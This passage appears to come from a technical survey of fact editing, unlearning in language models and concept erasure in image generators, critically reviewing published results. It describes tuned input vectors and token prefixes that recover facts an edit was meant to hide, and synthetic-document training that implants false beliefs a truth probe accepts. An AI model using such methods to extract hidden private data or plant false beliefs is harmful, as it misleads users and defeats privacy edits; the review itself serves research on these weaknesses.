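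Across three models and five editing methods, the vectors restored the model's original top prediction for 80.07% of the unseen facts. Holmov and colleagues' mask restored it for about 73% in the same comparison. The vectors also worked when tuned on one editing method and tested on another. Even CoME, a method designed to unlearn the old fact during the edit, left 77–84% of the original predictions recoverable.

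These vectors don't correspond to words, so a user can't type them into a chatbot. When Baser and colleagues searched for a prefix of ordinary tokens instead, average recovery fell to 49.0%. This is still a serious weakness for an edit meant to hide private information, since anyone with the prefix could use it.

"Recovered" means that the model's next prediction matches the one it made before the edit, whether or not that prediction was true. Unedited GPT-2 XL gave the correct fact only 21.7% of the time, compared with 52.8% for Llama 3 8B, so many of GPT-2 XL's recovered predictions can't have been correct. Guessing may also raise the recovery rate, because many facts share an answer. The 1,700 facts in Holmov and colleagues' ROME test set have only 204 different original answers.

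The vectors also improved unedited models. Correct answers rose from 35.8% to 55.1%, averaged over all the settings. The vectors therefore seem to help the model retrieve facts in general, as well as counteract edits.

The two-number example suggests how the vectors counteract an edit. Text placed before the subject changes the key at the subject's last token, and a different key can receive much less of the update. Baser and colleagues measured this for MEMIT and found that the vectors reduced the update's contribution to the activations by 82% on GPT-2 XL, 87% on GPT-J and 64% on Llama 3. But the contribution fell about as much for facts that the vectors failed to recover, so weakening the edit isn't enough by itself to recover a fact.

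### Old facts in multi-step answers

The old fact can also return without any special input. If an edit changes the US president from Obama to Biden, the model's answer for the president's wife should change from Michelle to Jill. Zhang and colleagues suggest that edited models often still answer "Michelle" because the old fact is partly active.

They measured this with a "retain score", the old answer's score on the edited prompt in standard deviations above the average over the vocabulary. When a question depended on several edits, they added the scores. Models edited with ROME gave more old answers and fewer correct ones as the total rose. This correlation is weak evidence by itself, because the total also depends on how many edits a question involves.

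A better test is to remove the old fact and see whether the answers improve. The researchers' method, KELE, adds an erasure penalty to the second step of ROME:

L_e = max(0, D_o − D_[k])

D_o is the old answer's score and D_[k] is the k-th highest score in the vocabulary. The penalty lowers D_o until the old answer drops out of the top k. KELE tunes a single vector both to reduce this penalty and to predict the new answer, so one update erases the old answer and writes the new one.

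The table shows results on MQuAKE-3K, a set of questions that take two to four steps to answer, with the best earlier method for each model. The last column gives the remainder.

| Model | Edit | Correct new answer | Old answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 5.5% | 35.2% | 59.3% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 14.6% | 18.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-J | KELE | 16.4% | 13.3% | 70.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 7.7% | 48.4% | 43.8% |
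| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 17.1% | 33.8% | 49.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | KELE | 19.0% | 27.4% | 53.6% |

Erasure helps only a little. On GPT-J, KELE reduced old answers by 5.1 percentage points but increased correct ones by only 1.8, so at the second step of the question it mostly removed old answers without putting correct ones in their place. Raising k reduced the old answers further, but the correct ones did not increase after k = 1. Leftover knowledge therefore explains only part of the failure. The models' limited ability to reason explains some of the rest, since GPT-J answered only about a third of these questions correctly before any edit.

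### "Is" and "is not"

Multi-step questions are hard for small models, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that an edit is shallow. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, used much simpler tests. In one, they edited a model to give English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, then prompted it with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", where "English" should no longer be the answer. They also made the reverse edit, teaching the model that her mother tongue "is not English", and tested it with the ordinary prompt. In a third test, they asked the model whether the edited statement was true or false.

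The experiments covered nine editing methods on two models, with 2,000 edits per dataset. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B, after MEMIT edits, gave the answer the edit was meant to produce, and how often it accepted the edited statement as true.

| Dataset | Edited with "is", tested with "is" | Edited with "is", tested with "is not" | Edited with "is not", tested with "is" | Judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
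| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% | 64.6% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% | 64.4% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 32.8% |
| WikiCounterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% | 60.9% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that edits create a shortcut from the subject to the target that bypasses the words between them. The way ROME and MEMIT choose the key makes this likely. A language model processes text from left to right, so at "Darrieux" it has not yet reached "is" or "is not". Both prompts therefore produce the same key, and the edit inserts the same value. Only later layers could take the "not" into account, and they receive an unusually strong signal for "English".

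The "is not" prompts are less conclusive without results for unedited models, which Liu and colleagues do not give. Even before editing, a model that has learned that Darrieux was French might well answer that her mother tongue is not English. On WikiCounterfact, Llama gave the target after "is not" in only 4–8% of its answers across the nine methods, which contradicts the researchers' claim that all the methods fail on every dataset. The reverse edit is more convincing, because teaching a model that something is *not* English gives no reason to expect "English" as the answer to the ordinary prompt.

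True-or-false results depend heavily on the model. After the same MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5 7B labeled only 37.3% of the edited CounterFact statements as true, although it completed 93.4% of the ordinary prompts with the target answer.

### Scores that flatter the edit

Some reported success rates are inflated even when the model is tested on the same question used in the edit. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct questions they had answered wrong. On Llama 2 7B, six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier evaluations.

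Those evaluations often used teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer at every step. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the model is given "Wilhelm Conrad" before it has to produce the surname, even if it would have started with another name. The tests also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hides anything the model would write afterwards. Yang and colleagues changed these conditions one at a time on Llama 3 8B. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a method that fine-tunes a small part of the model.

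| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct earlier tokens supplied | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 100% | 96.7% | 92.9% |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 100% | 95.4% | 88.6% |
| Output runs until the model stops | 20.2% | 47.8% | 46.1% |
| Prompt includes task instructions | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Scores drop by far the most when the model is allowed to finish its output. With task instructions in the prompt but the output cut off, ROME still scored 78.3%. When allowed to finish, some edited models repeated the name over and over, while others added false claims, such as that April Fools' Day on "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Repeating a name is a different failure from not knowing it, so the low scores partly reflect an inability to stop. In the terms used here, many of these edits put the target in the output but also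 corrupted the text around it.

Repeated editing is much more destructive. After 1,000 sequential edits, average success across methods and models was about 10%. ROME and MEMIT scored 0.2% or less. FT-M averaged about 40%, but it severely disrupted the models' answers to unrelated questions.

### Training on documents

A fact that a model learns in ordinary training usually appears in many texts and connects to other facts. Synthetic document fine-tuning imitates this. A language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the new fact for granted, and the developer trains the target model on them.

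Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this method with AlphaEdit, a newer relative of MEMIT, and with prompts written to persuade the model. They inserted 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For the document method, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents per fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages so that it wouldn't bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

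The document-trained models used the false fact in tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Most also defended it through four rounds of argument with another model. Persuasive prompts produced similar behaviour on the indirect tasks, but the prompted models often gave up the fact when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly on nearly everything, though it was at a disadvantage because the researchers had to break each detailed story into single-sentence edits.

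In a simple test, the new fact appeared to have replaced the old one inside the model. Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe on general knowledge to distinguish true statements from false ones. For all but the most absurd facts, the probe usually classified the inserted statement as true and the original as false. A stricter probe, trained on other inserted facts, still classified most of the false insertions as false. It missed only the most plausible ones, such as invented details of recent events.

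Implanted facts that contradicted basic knowledge were fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find errors in a text. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that such beliefs may be role-play or depend on context, and that training on documents doesn't make it easier to tell what a model believes.

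More recent evidence also favours extensive training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained on 200 to 500 documents per fact to accept whatever facts their prompt lists. They believed the facts more firmly than an ordinary model with the same prompt, but were easier to argue out of them than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. The two kinds of training also differ in the role of the prompt, so the comparison can't show whether that or the number of documents matters more.

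Even when an edit implants a new fact deeply, it may not erase the old one. Slocum and colleagues also gave the cake fact to Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in text before answering. One of its reasoning traces mentioned that 350°F is common advice, discussed both temperatures, and ended with 450°F.

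## Unlearning and what the model says instead

Unlike fact editing, unlearning often specifies only which answers the model should stop giving and leaves open what it should say instead. Depending on the training objective, the model then repeats itself, paraphrases the old answer, makes up a new one or refuses to answer.

### The forget set and the retrained model

Unlearning uses two collections of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, write the usual objective as

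L = E_F[L_f] + λ E_R[L_r]

L_f is the forget loss, averaged over the forget set F, and L_r is the retain loss, averaged over the retain set R. The weight λ sets the balance between them. The retain loss is typically the ordinary training loss or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

Many experiments use TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. Researchers train a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget, for example, 20 of them. Because the authors are fictional, researchers can easily produce the ideal result for comparison by training the same starting model on only the other 180.

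*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) gives an example from a model retrained to forget an author. When asked for the full name of a writer on leadership who was born in Taipei on 11 May 1991, the model outputs "Chien-Ming Li", a plausible but made-up name, instead of the forgotten answer, Hsiao Yun-Hwa.

Researchers disagree about whether an unlearned model should make up answers, as a model retrained without the data does. *Position* (2026) argues that made-up answers are to be expected when evidence is missing, and that the unlearned model only has to behave like the retrained one. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls false answers acceptable for the same reason. Gu and colleagues call them dishonest and want the model to admit that it doesn't know. Matching the retrained model fits a request to delete someone's data, where the aim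 is to undo the data's influence. Admitting ignorance is better for users, who can't tell an invented name like "Chien-Ming Li" from a real answer.

A reference model can also be faulty. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compare their results with a "Gold-standard" model, which they produced by unlearning the exact facts it had been trained on rather than by retraining. When they asked it how Hsiao Yun-Hwa identifies in terms of gender, its answer described the name as a term for a person's gender and then became repetitive.

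### What each objective specifies

In the table, p(y) is the probability the model gives to the forgotten answer y after the prompt, and p₀(y) is the probability the original model gives to it. Training lowers the average of each loss over the forget set.

| Method | Forget loss | What it puts in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | log p(y) | Nothing specified |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | (2/β) log(1 + (p(y)/p₀(y))^β) | Nothing specified |
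| Representation misdirection (RMU) | ‖h − c·u‖², averaged over tokens | A random internal vector u, but no words |
| "I don't know" training | −log p(refusal) | A refusal |
| Alternative answers | −log p(alternative answer) | A generic or false answer |
| DF-MCQ | KL(P ‖ uniform) over answer options | Equal probabilities for all options |

For RMU, h is the activation at a chosen layer and c sets the length of the vector. For DF-MCQ, P is the model's probability distribution over the options of a multiple-choice question.

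### Repetition and paraphrase

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability of the forgotten answer. If a single step of size η could change the token scores directly, it would change them as follows:

- The forgotten token's score falls by η(1 − p_y).
- Every other token v gains η·p_v.

In the earlier example, "Austin" had a probability of 80%, "Dallas" 8% and "a" 4%. A step with η = 1 lowers the score of "Austin" by 0.2 and raises "Dallas" by 0.08 and "a" by 0.04, so the most likely alternatives gain the most. As "Austin" becomes less probable, the decrease in its score per step grows towards 1, and because log p has no lower limit, training can always reduce it further. In a real model, these steps change weights that the model also uses to answer other questions.

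Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, observed both effects on TOFU. Gradient ascent first raised the probability of answers that the original model already ranked high, often paraphrases of the forgotten one. They call this the squeezing effect. Later, the probability of those answers collapsed too. When asked about the professions of Takashi Nakamura's parents, a mechanic and a florist, the model wrote "always" over and over. It scored 0.00, the best possible, on all three standard measures of forgetting, so the measures could not distinguish forgetting from a broken model.

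NPO reduces the push as forgetting proceeds. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

2r^β / (1 + r^β), with r = p(y)/p₀(y)

This factor starts at 1 and, with β = 1, falls to 0.18 once the answer has a tenth of its original probability. The model therefore stays fluent for longer, but paraphrases of the answer also persist for longer. Before unlearning, the model answered that Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, it answered, "She mainly writes in English."

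English is an easy guess that a retrained model might also make. Li and colleagues' comparison over many questions is better evidence. In it, another language model judged NPO's answers considerably closer to the originals than the retrained model's answers were.

Their remedy is to train against the model's own likely answers as well as the original ones. When Llama 3.1 8B had to forget 5% of the authors, this gave it a combined score for forgetting and general ability of 0.60, compared with 0.53 for NPO and 0.62 for retraining. The method makes more of the nearby answers unlikely, but it still doesn't specify a replacement.

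### A random vector in place of knowledge

RMU trains the model so that text from the forget set produces activations close to a random vector. In Li and colleagues' tests, RMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, from 64% to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58% to 55%. NPO lowered biology accuracy to 27%, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy to 44%.

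The random vector represents no concept, so it doesn't steer later layers toward any particular answer, but they may still produce fluent text. Gu and colleagues asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks. The RMU model made up a description of the drug, while the NPO model produced repetitive tokens. Across the biology questions, the RMU model refused or expressed uncertainty only 1.4% of the time, slightly less often than the original model, which could answer many of them correctly.

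### Learned and spurious ignorance

A model trained to say "I don't know" about a removed concept may also say it in response to questions it should still answer. Kim and colleagues tried this training on TOFU without any retain data and measured how much of the correct answer's wording appeared in the model's answers. This overlap fell from 0.98 to 0.02 for the authors the model was meant to forget, but it also fell to about 0.02 for the authors it should have remembered and for general facts about the world.

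The forgotten answers were still fairly accessible even though the model refused to give them. When Kim and colleagues supplied the correct answer and measured the probability the model assigned to it, they got 0.67, compared with 0.30 after gradient ascent. Gu and colleagues found a similar mismatch with a refusal method meant to preserve other answers. The model often refused open questions about hazardous biology but still scored well on multiple-choice questions about the same material.

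Some models seem to answer "I don't know" for reasons unrelated to what they know. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as option E to multiple-choice questions. Models trained with gradient ascent and its variants chose it very often, and they continued to choose E when its text was "I like the weather in California." When the researchers shuffled the options, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7% of the time, both close to the 20% expected by chance. The model had apparently learned in training to avoid options A to D.

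Gu and colleagues propose ReVa, which adds a refusal to a model after RMU:

1. Collect 20 prompts that the RMU model refuses, and extract a direction r from its activations.
2. Train the model again on the forget set, using RMU's loss with r in place of the random vector u.

The loss is ‖h − c·r‖², averaged over tokens. This is meant to put the model into the internal state that accompanies a refusal, without training it on particular words. The researchers then asked each question and, if the model refused, asked again. The table also includes BLUR, another method that randomises internal features.

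| Model | Refuses at first | Refuses both times | Chooses "I don't know" as an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% | 8.8% |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.4% | 26.2% | 19.3% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% | 7.2% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% | 9.2% |

Models trained with ReVa refuse the first question about as often as models given "I don't know" training, but about 75% of those that refused still refused at the second question, compared with 41% for "I don't know" training. After BLUR, 98% did. ReVa took 5.9 minutes of training, compared with 211 minutes for the refusal method that Gu and colleagues tested by itself.

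The multiple-choice results are much weaker. A model that recognised its ignorance should often choose "I don't know", but the model trained with RMU and ReVa did so in only 7.2% of cases, less often than with RMU alone. ReVa therefore seems to teach the model a way of responding to open questions. Gu and colleagues did not test whether further training restores the hazardous knowledge, so the stable refusals are not evidence that it was erased.

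### Unlearning or obfuscation

Other methods train the model to give a different answer. Who's Harry Potter (WHP), a 2023 method, pairs prompts about the material to be forgotten with generic continuations. A later version, WHP+, takes passages about unrelated people and replaces their names with the name of the person to be forgotten. The edited model should then describe that person as if describing someone else.

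*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) calls this obfuscation because it adds false connections without removing the true one. After WHP+, the paper's model said that the Italian writer Benedetto Varchi was born in New York City. The false connections also spread, so that when asked about Rantzau, the birthplace of the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, the model described a small village in the state of New York.

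Sun and colleagues base the distinction on entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

After unlearning, the model's entropy over possible answers should match that of a model trained without the fact. Obfuscation moves probability from the true answer to a few false ones, so the model remains too certain. The researchers detect this by asking about the same fact in several ways, and they report that obfuscation methods often fail such tests. For example, an obfuscated model may give the wrong birthplace for Wattenbach when asked an open question, yet confirm that he was born in Rantzau when asked directly, or pick Rantzau from a list.

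Suppose the options are Vienna, Rantzau and Berlin, and the original model gives them probabilities of 5%, 90% and 5% (these numbers are invented), for an entropy of 0.39. If training on false passages moves the probabilities to 4%, 48% and 48%, the entropy rises to 0.83. Equal probabilities would give an entropy of log 3, or 1.10.

Their own method, DF-MCQ, trains the model towards complete indifference. They have the model write 20 passages about the target person and turn these into 300–400 multiple-choice questions. For a question with C options, the loss is

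KL(P ‖ uniform) = log C − H(P)

so lowering it is the same as raising the entropy. The method doesn't need to know which option is correct. A second loss keeps the model's choices close to the original ones on questions about 100 other people.

Sun and colleagues used DF-MCQ to remove knowledge of ten people from Llama 3.1 8B. The model then refused 92.7% of open questions about them, typically by saying that it could find no information. It still correctly placed Rantzau in Schleswig-Holstein. The refusals are striking because the loss contains only option letters and no refusal text. But the researchers adjusted the learning rate until the model refused, which partly explains the high refusal rate.

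When a model spreads its probability evenly across the possible answers and then refuses, the edit has both removed the old answer from the output and substituted a refusal for it. The refusal may be a good substitute, but it doesn't show that the fact was erased. The model could have learned to spread its probability evenly whenever it sees Wattenbach's name, while keeping the fact in its weights. Multiple-choice tests can't rule this out, since the method trains on questions of the same form.

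A model that had never read about Wattenbach could still infer from his name that he was more likely born in Rantzau than in Lima, so its distribution over birthplaces should not be flat. By Sun and colleagues' own definition, the unlearned model should be as uncertain as this model, not as uncertain as possible. They also expect a model without the relevant knowledge to refuse, but whether it does depends on its other training. The retrained TOFU model lacked the knowledge and answered "Chien-Ming Li" instead of refusing.

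### Recall and hallucination

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied which forgotten facts come back and which turn into inventions. They used questions about Harry Potter and about US senators, four models, and two methods, WHP and gradient ascent with a KL penalty on the retain set. Language models, calibrated against human ratings, sorted the answers into three categories:

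- **Factual recall:** the correct information.
- **Non-factual content:** plausible but incorrect information.
- **Hallucination:** fabricated content unrelated to the subject, or incoherent text.

Shah and colleagues scored each prompt by how closely the people and things it names are connected to the central figures of the subject:

score = Σ_n freq(n) × 0.85^hops(n)

Here freq(n) is how often the prompt names n, and hops(n) is the number of links between n and the nearest central figure. Two names are linked if they appear together in the source texts. A prompt that names a central figure and someone two links away, once each, scores 1 + 0.85² = 1.72.

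They then fitted a statistical model to 28,800 responses. A positive number in the table means a higher score made the outcome more likely.

| Model | Effect on recall | Effect on hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.89 | −0.87 |
| After WHP | +0.27 | −0.24 |
| After gradient ascent with KL | −0.57 | +0.58 |

Before unlearning, the model gives more correct answers and hallucinates less on well-connected prompts. This pattern is weaker after WHP and reverses after gradient ascent, with well-connected prompts producing fewer correct answers and more hallucinations. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many other forgotten facts, so gradient ascent damages those weights repeatedly.

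Recall and hallucination move in opposite directions partly because the scoring never counts an answer as both. The scoring doesn't guarantee this pattern, though, because a change in plausible errors could have offset the change in recall instead.

The reversal is less certain. Shah and colleagues also reworded the questions, for instance by having the user claim to be a Hogwarts records official. This wording had the highest average connection score, so it should have reduced recall after gradient ascent, but recall rose by 5 to 17 percentage points in all eight combinations of subject and model. In the statistical model, the official tone itself has a small negative effect, so it doesn't explain the rise either.

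### Damage to unrelated questions

Unlearning can also leave a model unable to answer harmless questions. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for "knowledge holes", which are questions not covered by the forget set that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly. To find holes near the forgotten material, they wrote harmless questions around keywords from harmful texts. Another language model rated the answers from 1 to 10, with 1 usually meaning an incomplete or unintelligible answer.

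| Method | Nearby questions rated 1 after unlearning | MMLU accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with KL | 75.2% | 53.5% → 51.6% |
| LLMU | 38.5% | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| NPO with retain data | 31.7% | 53.5% → 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 58.5% → 57.4% |

None of the original models' answers to the nearby questions got a 1. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on irrelevant responses. The RMU row comes from a different model and forget set, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. But in every row, MMLU scores reflect little of the damage, perhaps partly because the test only requires the model to choose an answer, not write one.

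Ko and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train another model to write questions that the unlearned models fail. On the resulting questions, which also covered more distant topics, the RMU model got the lowest rating 98.7% of the time. The search kept only questions that had already produced very bad answers, so this figure doesn't measure how often the model fails on ordinary questions. It does prove that many questions produce very bad answers.

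Repairing the holes was difficult. When Ko and colleagues trained the LLMU model on the questions they had found, its average rating on nearby questions rose from 3.5 to more than 7. But the share of harmful responses to the forget set also rose, from 0% to 10% with one form of training and to 90% with another. They also added the questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning. Over three rounds, the share of nearby questions with the lowest rating fell from 38.5% to 8.1%, rose to 65.2%, then fell to 27.6%.

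A poorly chosen forget set makes the damage worse. Kim and colleagues gave a model ten facts about each of 20 TOFU authors, then used gradient ascent to remove five of the ten. The average probability of the correct answer fell to 0.31 for the five targeted facts. For the other five it fell only to 0.62, close to the 0.66 for authors not targeted for unlearning. The unlearning did not spread to the model's other knowledge of the same authors.

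When Kim and colleagues added five facts per author that the model had never learned, the probability for unrelated authors fell further, to 0.41. The gradient formula may explain why. Gradient ascent pushes against an answer in proportion to 1 − p_y, so the push is strongest for answers to which the model already assigns low probability, such as facts it never learned.

### Bringing back the original answer

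Sometimes a model has a correct answer to return to after unlearning. If it learned facts first and falsehoods later, unlearning the falsehoods should bring the facts back. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RESTOR* with 50 entities, mostly people such as Nelson Mandela, and 1,051 entity-property pairs, such as Mandela and his place of birth.

Researchers trained Llama 3 8B, which initially answered 65% of the questions correctly, on 3,000 passages that each mixed five false facts about one entity with true facts about other things. In the version with 20 true facts per passage, accuracy fell to 45.7%. The researchers then applied unlearning methods to the same passages, without showing the model the correct answers.

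The first three columns of results cover questions that the original model answered correctly and the corrupted model got wrong. The fourth covers questions that both models answered correctly.

| Method | True answer returns | New wrong answer | Same wrong answer | Correct answer lost | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 63.4% |
| KL | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% | 26.3% | 42.0% |
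| Gradient ascent | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% | 32.1% | 35.3% |

All three methods usually remove the false answer, but only NPO usually restores the true one. Gradient ascent leaves the model less accurate than it was before unlearning. It spreads probability over other plausible answers, so the model often replaces one false birthplace with another.

The squeezing effect may explain NPO's success. On TOFU, lowering the probability of a private fact was a failure because it promoted paraphrases of that fact. Here, lowering the probability of a false fact promotes the next most probable answer, which is often the true one. The results fit this explanation because correct answers returned more often for properties that the original model predicted well, such as citizenship, than for difficult ones, such as cause of death.

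One problem with the other methods is that four fifths of the facts in each passage were true, and training against the passage also trains the model against those. When Rezaei and colleagues used passages with only the false facts, accuracy rose to 57.7% with KL and 47.5% with gradient ascent. NPO did not improve, scoring 60.5%.

This test is easier than undoing ordinary training, because Rezaei and colleagues used LoRA for both the corruption and the unlearning. LoRA trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the originals unchanged, so the true facts were probably still in the original weights, and NPO only had to make the model use them again.

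Even then, recovery depends on the forget set. Another experiment replaced common names in Wikipedia passages with those of five of the entities, so that, for example, every "John" became "Nelson Mandela". Accuracy on questions about the five fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and no method raised it above 32.4%. These passages confuse Mandela with many different people and don't consistently give one false answer to each question, so making the passages less likely does little to favour the true answer.

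## Erasing a concept from an image generator

A language model that has unlearned a concept can refuse to answer, but an image generator always draws something, so what replaces an erased concept is visible. This can make erasure look more thorough than it is. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a string of random letters produces a coherent picture. If an edited model draws an empty street for "image of a dog", it may have lost the concept, or it may still have the concept and that prompt may no longer trigger it.

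### How a prompt steers the picture

A text-to-image diffusion model starts with random noise and turns it into a picture over several steps. At each step t, a network receives the noisy picture x and the prompt c and predicts the noise, ε(x, c, t). The software then removes some of that noise. The prompt acts through attention layers that pass information from its words to each region of the picture. Stable Diffusion, the open model in most of these experiments, also runs the network with an empty prompt and exaggerates the difference:

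guided prediction = ε(x, t) + α[ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)]

Here ε(x, t) is the prediction for the empty prompt, and α is greater than 1. Suppose each prediction has only two numbers, (1, 1) for the empty prompt and (1, 3) for "church". With α = 7.5, the guided prediction is (1, 1) + 7.5 × (0, 2) = (1, 16). If an edit made the two predictions equal, the difference would be zero, and the model would draw whatever it draws for the empty prompt.

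### Erasing with and without a replacement

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, reverse the prompt's influence. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), trains a copy of the network until its prediction for the source concept c is close to

ε₀(x, t) − η[ε₀(x, c, t) − ε₀(x, t)]

where ε₀ is the original network and η sets the strength. With η = 1, the new prediction for "church" is (1, 1) − (0, 2) = (1, −1), which guidance turns into (1, −14). The edit pushes the picture away from churches without specifying what to draw instead.

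Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, have the editor choose a replacement, which they call the anchor. It is usually a broader concept, such as "cat" for the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat. (In the terms used here, the anchor is the target concept.) Training lowers

w_t ‖ε(x, c_anchor, t) − ε(x, c_source, t)‖

averaged over noisy pictures of the anchor and pairs of prompts such as "a cute little cat" and "a cute little Grumpy Cat". The weight w_t depends on the step. Training treats the anchor's prediction as fixed, so if the prediction for "cat" is (2, 1), the one for "Grumpy Cat" moves towards (2, 1).

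When an edit uses an anchor, the model draws the anchor in place of the source. Kumari and colleagues' models drew an ordinary cat for Grumpy Cat and another robot for R2D2. When a prompt asked for olive trees in the style of Van Gogh, the models still drew olive trees, but in a generic style. The exact anchor mattered little, and "British Shorthair cat" and "Felidae", the cat family, also worked. When the researchers used no anchor and raised the training loss on pictures of the source, longer training produced noisy images, much as gradient ascent made a language model repeat "always". *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) automates the choice of anchor by searching for a suitable one among the concepts closest to the source.

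ESD's results are less predictable. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, one per model, and used an image classifier to check the pictures. On average, it recognised the erased object in 12.6% of them, down from 78.2%. Recognition fell least for churches, from 73.8% to 54.2%. In some pictures, the edit had removed a distinctive detail, such as a church's crosses or a parachute's ribs, but left the object. Recognition of the other nine objects also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Raising η makes this damage worse. When the researchers erased nudity, increasing η from 1 to 10 raised the share of nudity removed from 83% to 92%, but the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%.

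### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways such edits might work. In avoidance, the edit changes how the prompt guides the picture, but the model can still draw the concept. In destruction, the prompt may still guide the model towards the concept, but the model can no longer draw it and draws something similar instead.

One study compared seven erasure methods on ten objects and three art styles. One test tuned a new word vector until the edited model drew the erased concept. In another, the original model ran the first 5 of 50 steps and the edited model finished the picture. For six of the methods, the table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier found the concept.

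| Method | Ordinary prompt | Tuned word vector | Finishing a started picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 75.0% |
| ESD, prompt attention only | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD, other layers | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 52.2% |

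UCE rewrites the attention weights that process the prompt. The task vector method trains a model to draw the concept more often, then shifts the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains against them.

With an ordinary prompt, all six methods seem to work. The other tests show that UCE and ESD mostly steer the model away from the concept, while gradient ascent and task vectors come closer to destroying it. The more destructive methods also do more harm to unrelated concepts, so part of their resistance may come from general damage. General damage can't explain all of it, because the gradient ascent model still draws about half of the unrelated concepts but almost never the erased one.

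The methods also differ in what the model generates instead of the erased concept. As the erasure got stronger, gradient ascent and task vectors tended to produce one consistent alternative close to the erased concept. ESD's pictures were more varied and resembled what the model generates without a prompt. This makes sense if reversing the "church" signal rules out churches but allows almost anything else. A consistent replacement doesn't prove that the concept was destroyed, though, since mapping the concept to an anchor also produces one by design.

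The division is not absolute. STEREO resisted tuned word vectors, but when the original model carried out the first 10 steps instead of 5, the concept returned in 21.2% of STEREO's pictures. Both tests are imperfect measures of what a model has kept. Researchers developed word-vector tuning to teach image generators new subjects, so it may teach the concept again. When the edited model finishes a picture that the original model started, the original may already have drawn the outline.

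### Red birds and blue chairs

An erased concept can also come back through an ordinary prompt. Kumari and colleagues' model no longer produced images in Van Gogh's style on request, but it still produced his *The Starry Night* for the prompt "starry night painting". Saha, Saha and colleagues tested this more widely in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), using 5,056 prompts and six erasure methods. The prompts combined 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials, as in "a small red wooden car".

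After the researchers erased "bird", the models still drew a bird when asked for a red bird. Across all variants of the erased objects, the object appeared in 23–34% of pictures, compared with 93% before the edit. Erasing a broad category barely affected its members. With "vehicle" erased, a request for a particular vehicle still produced one more than 90% of the time with every method. The corresponding rate was above 80% in seven of the 11 categories. Whether this counts as failure depends on the purpose of the edit, but someone who erases "vehicle" presumably wants to erase cars too.

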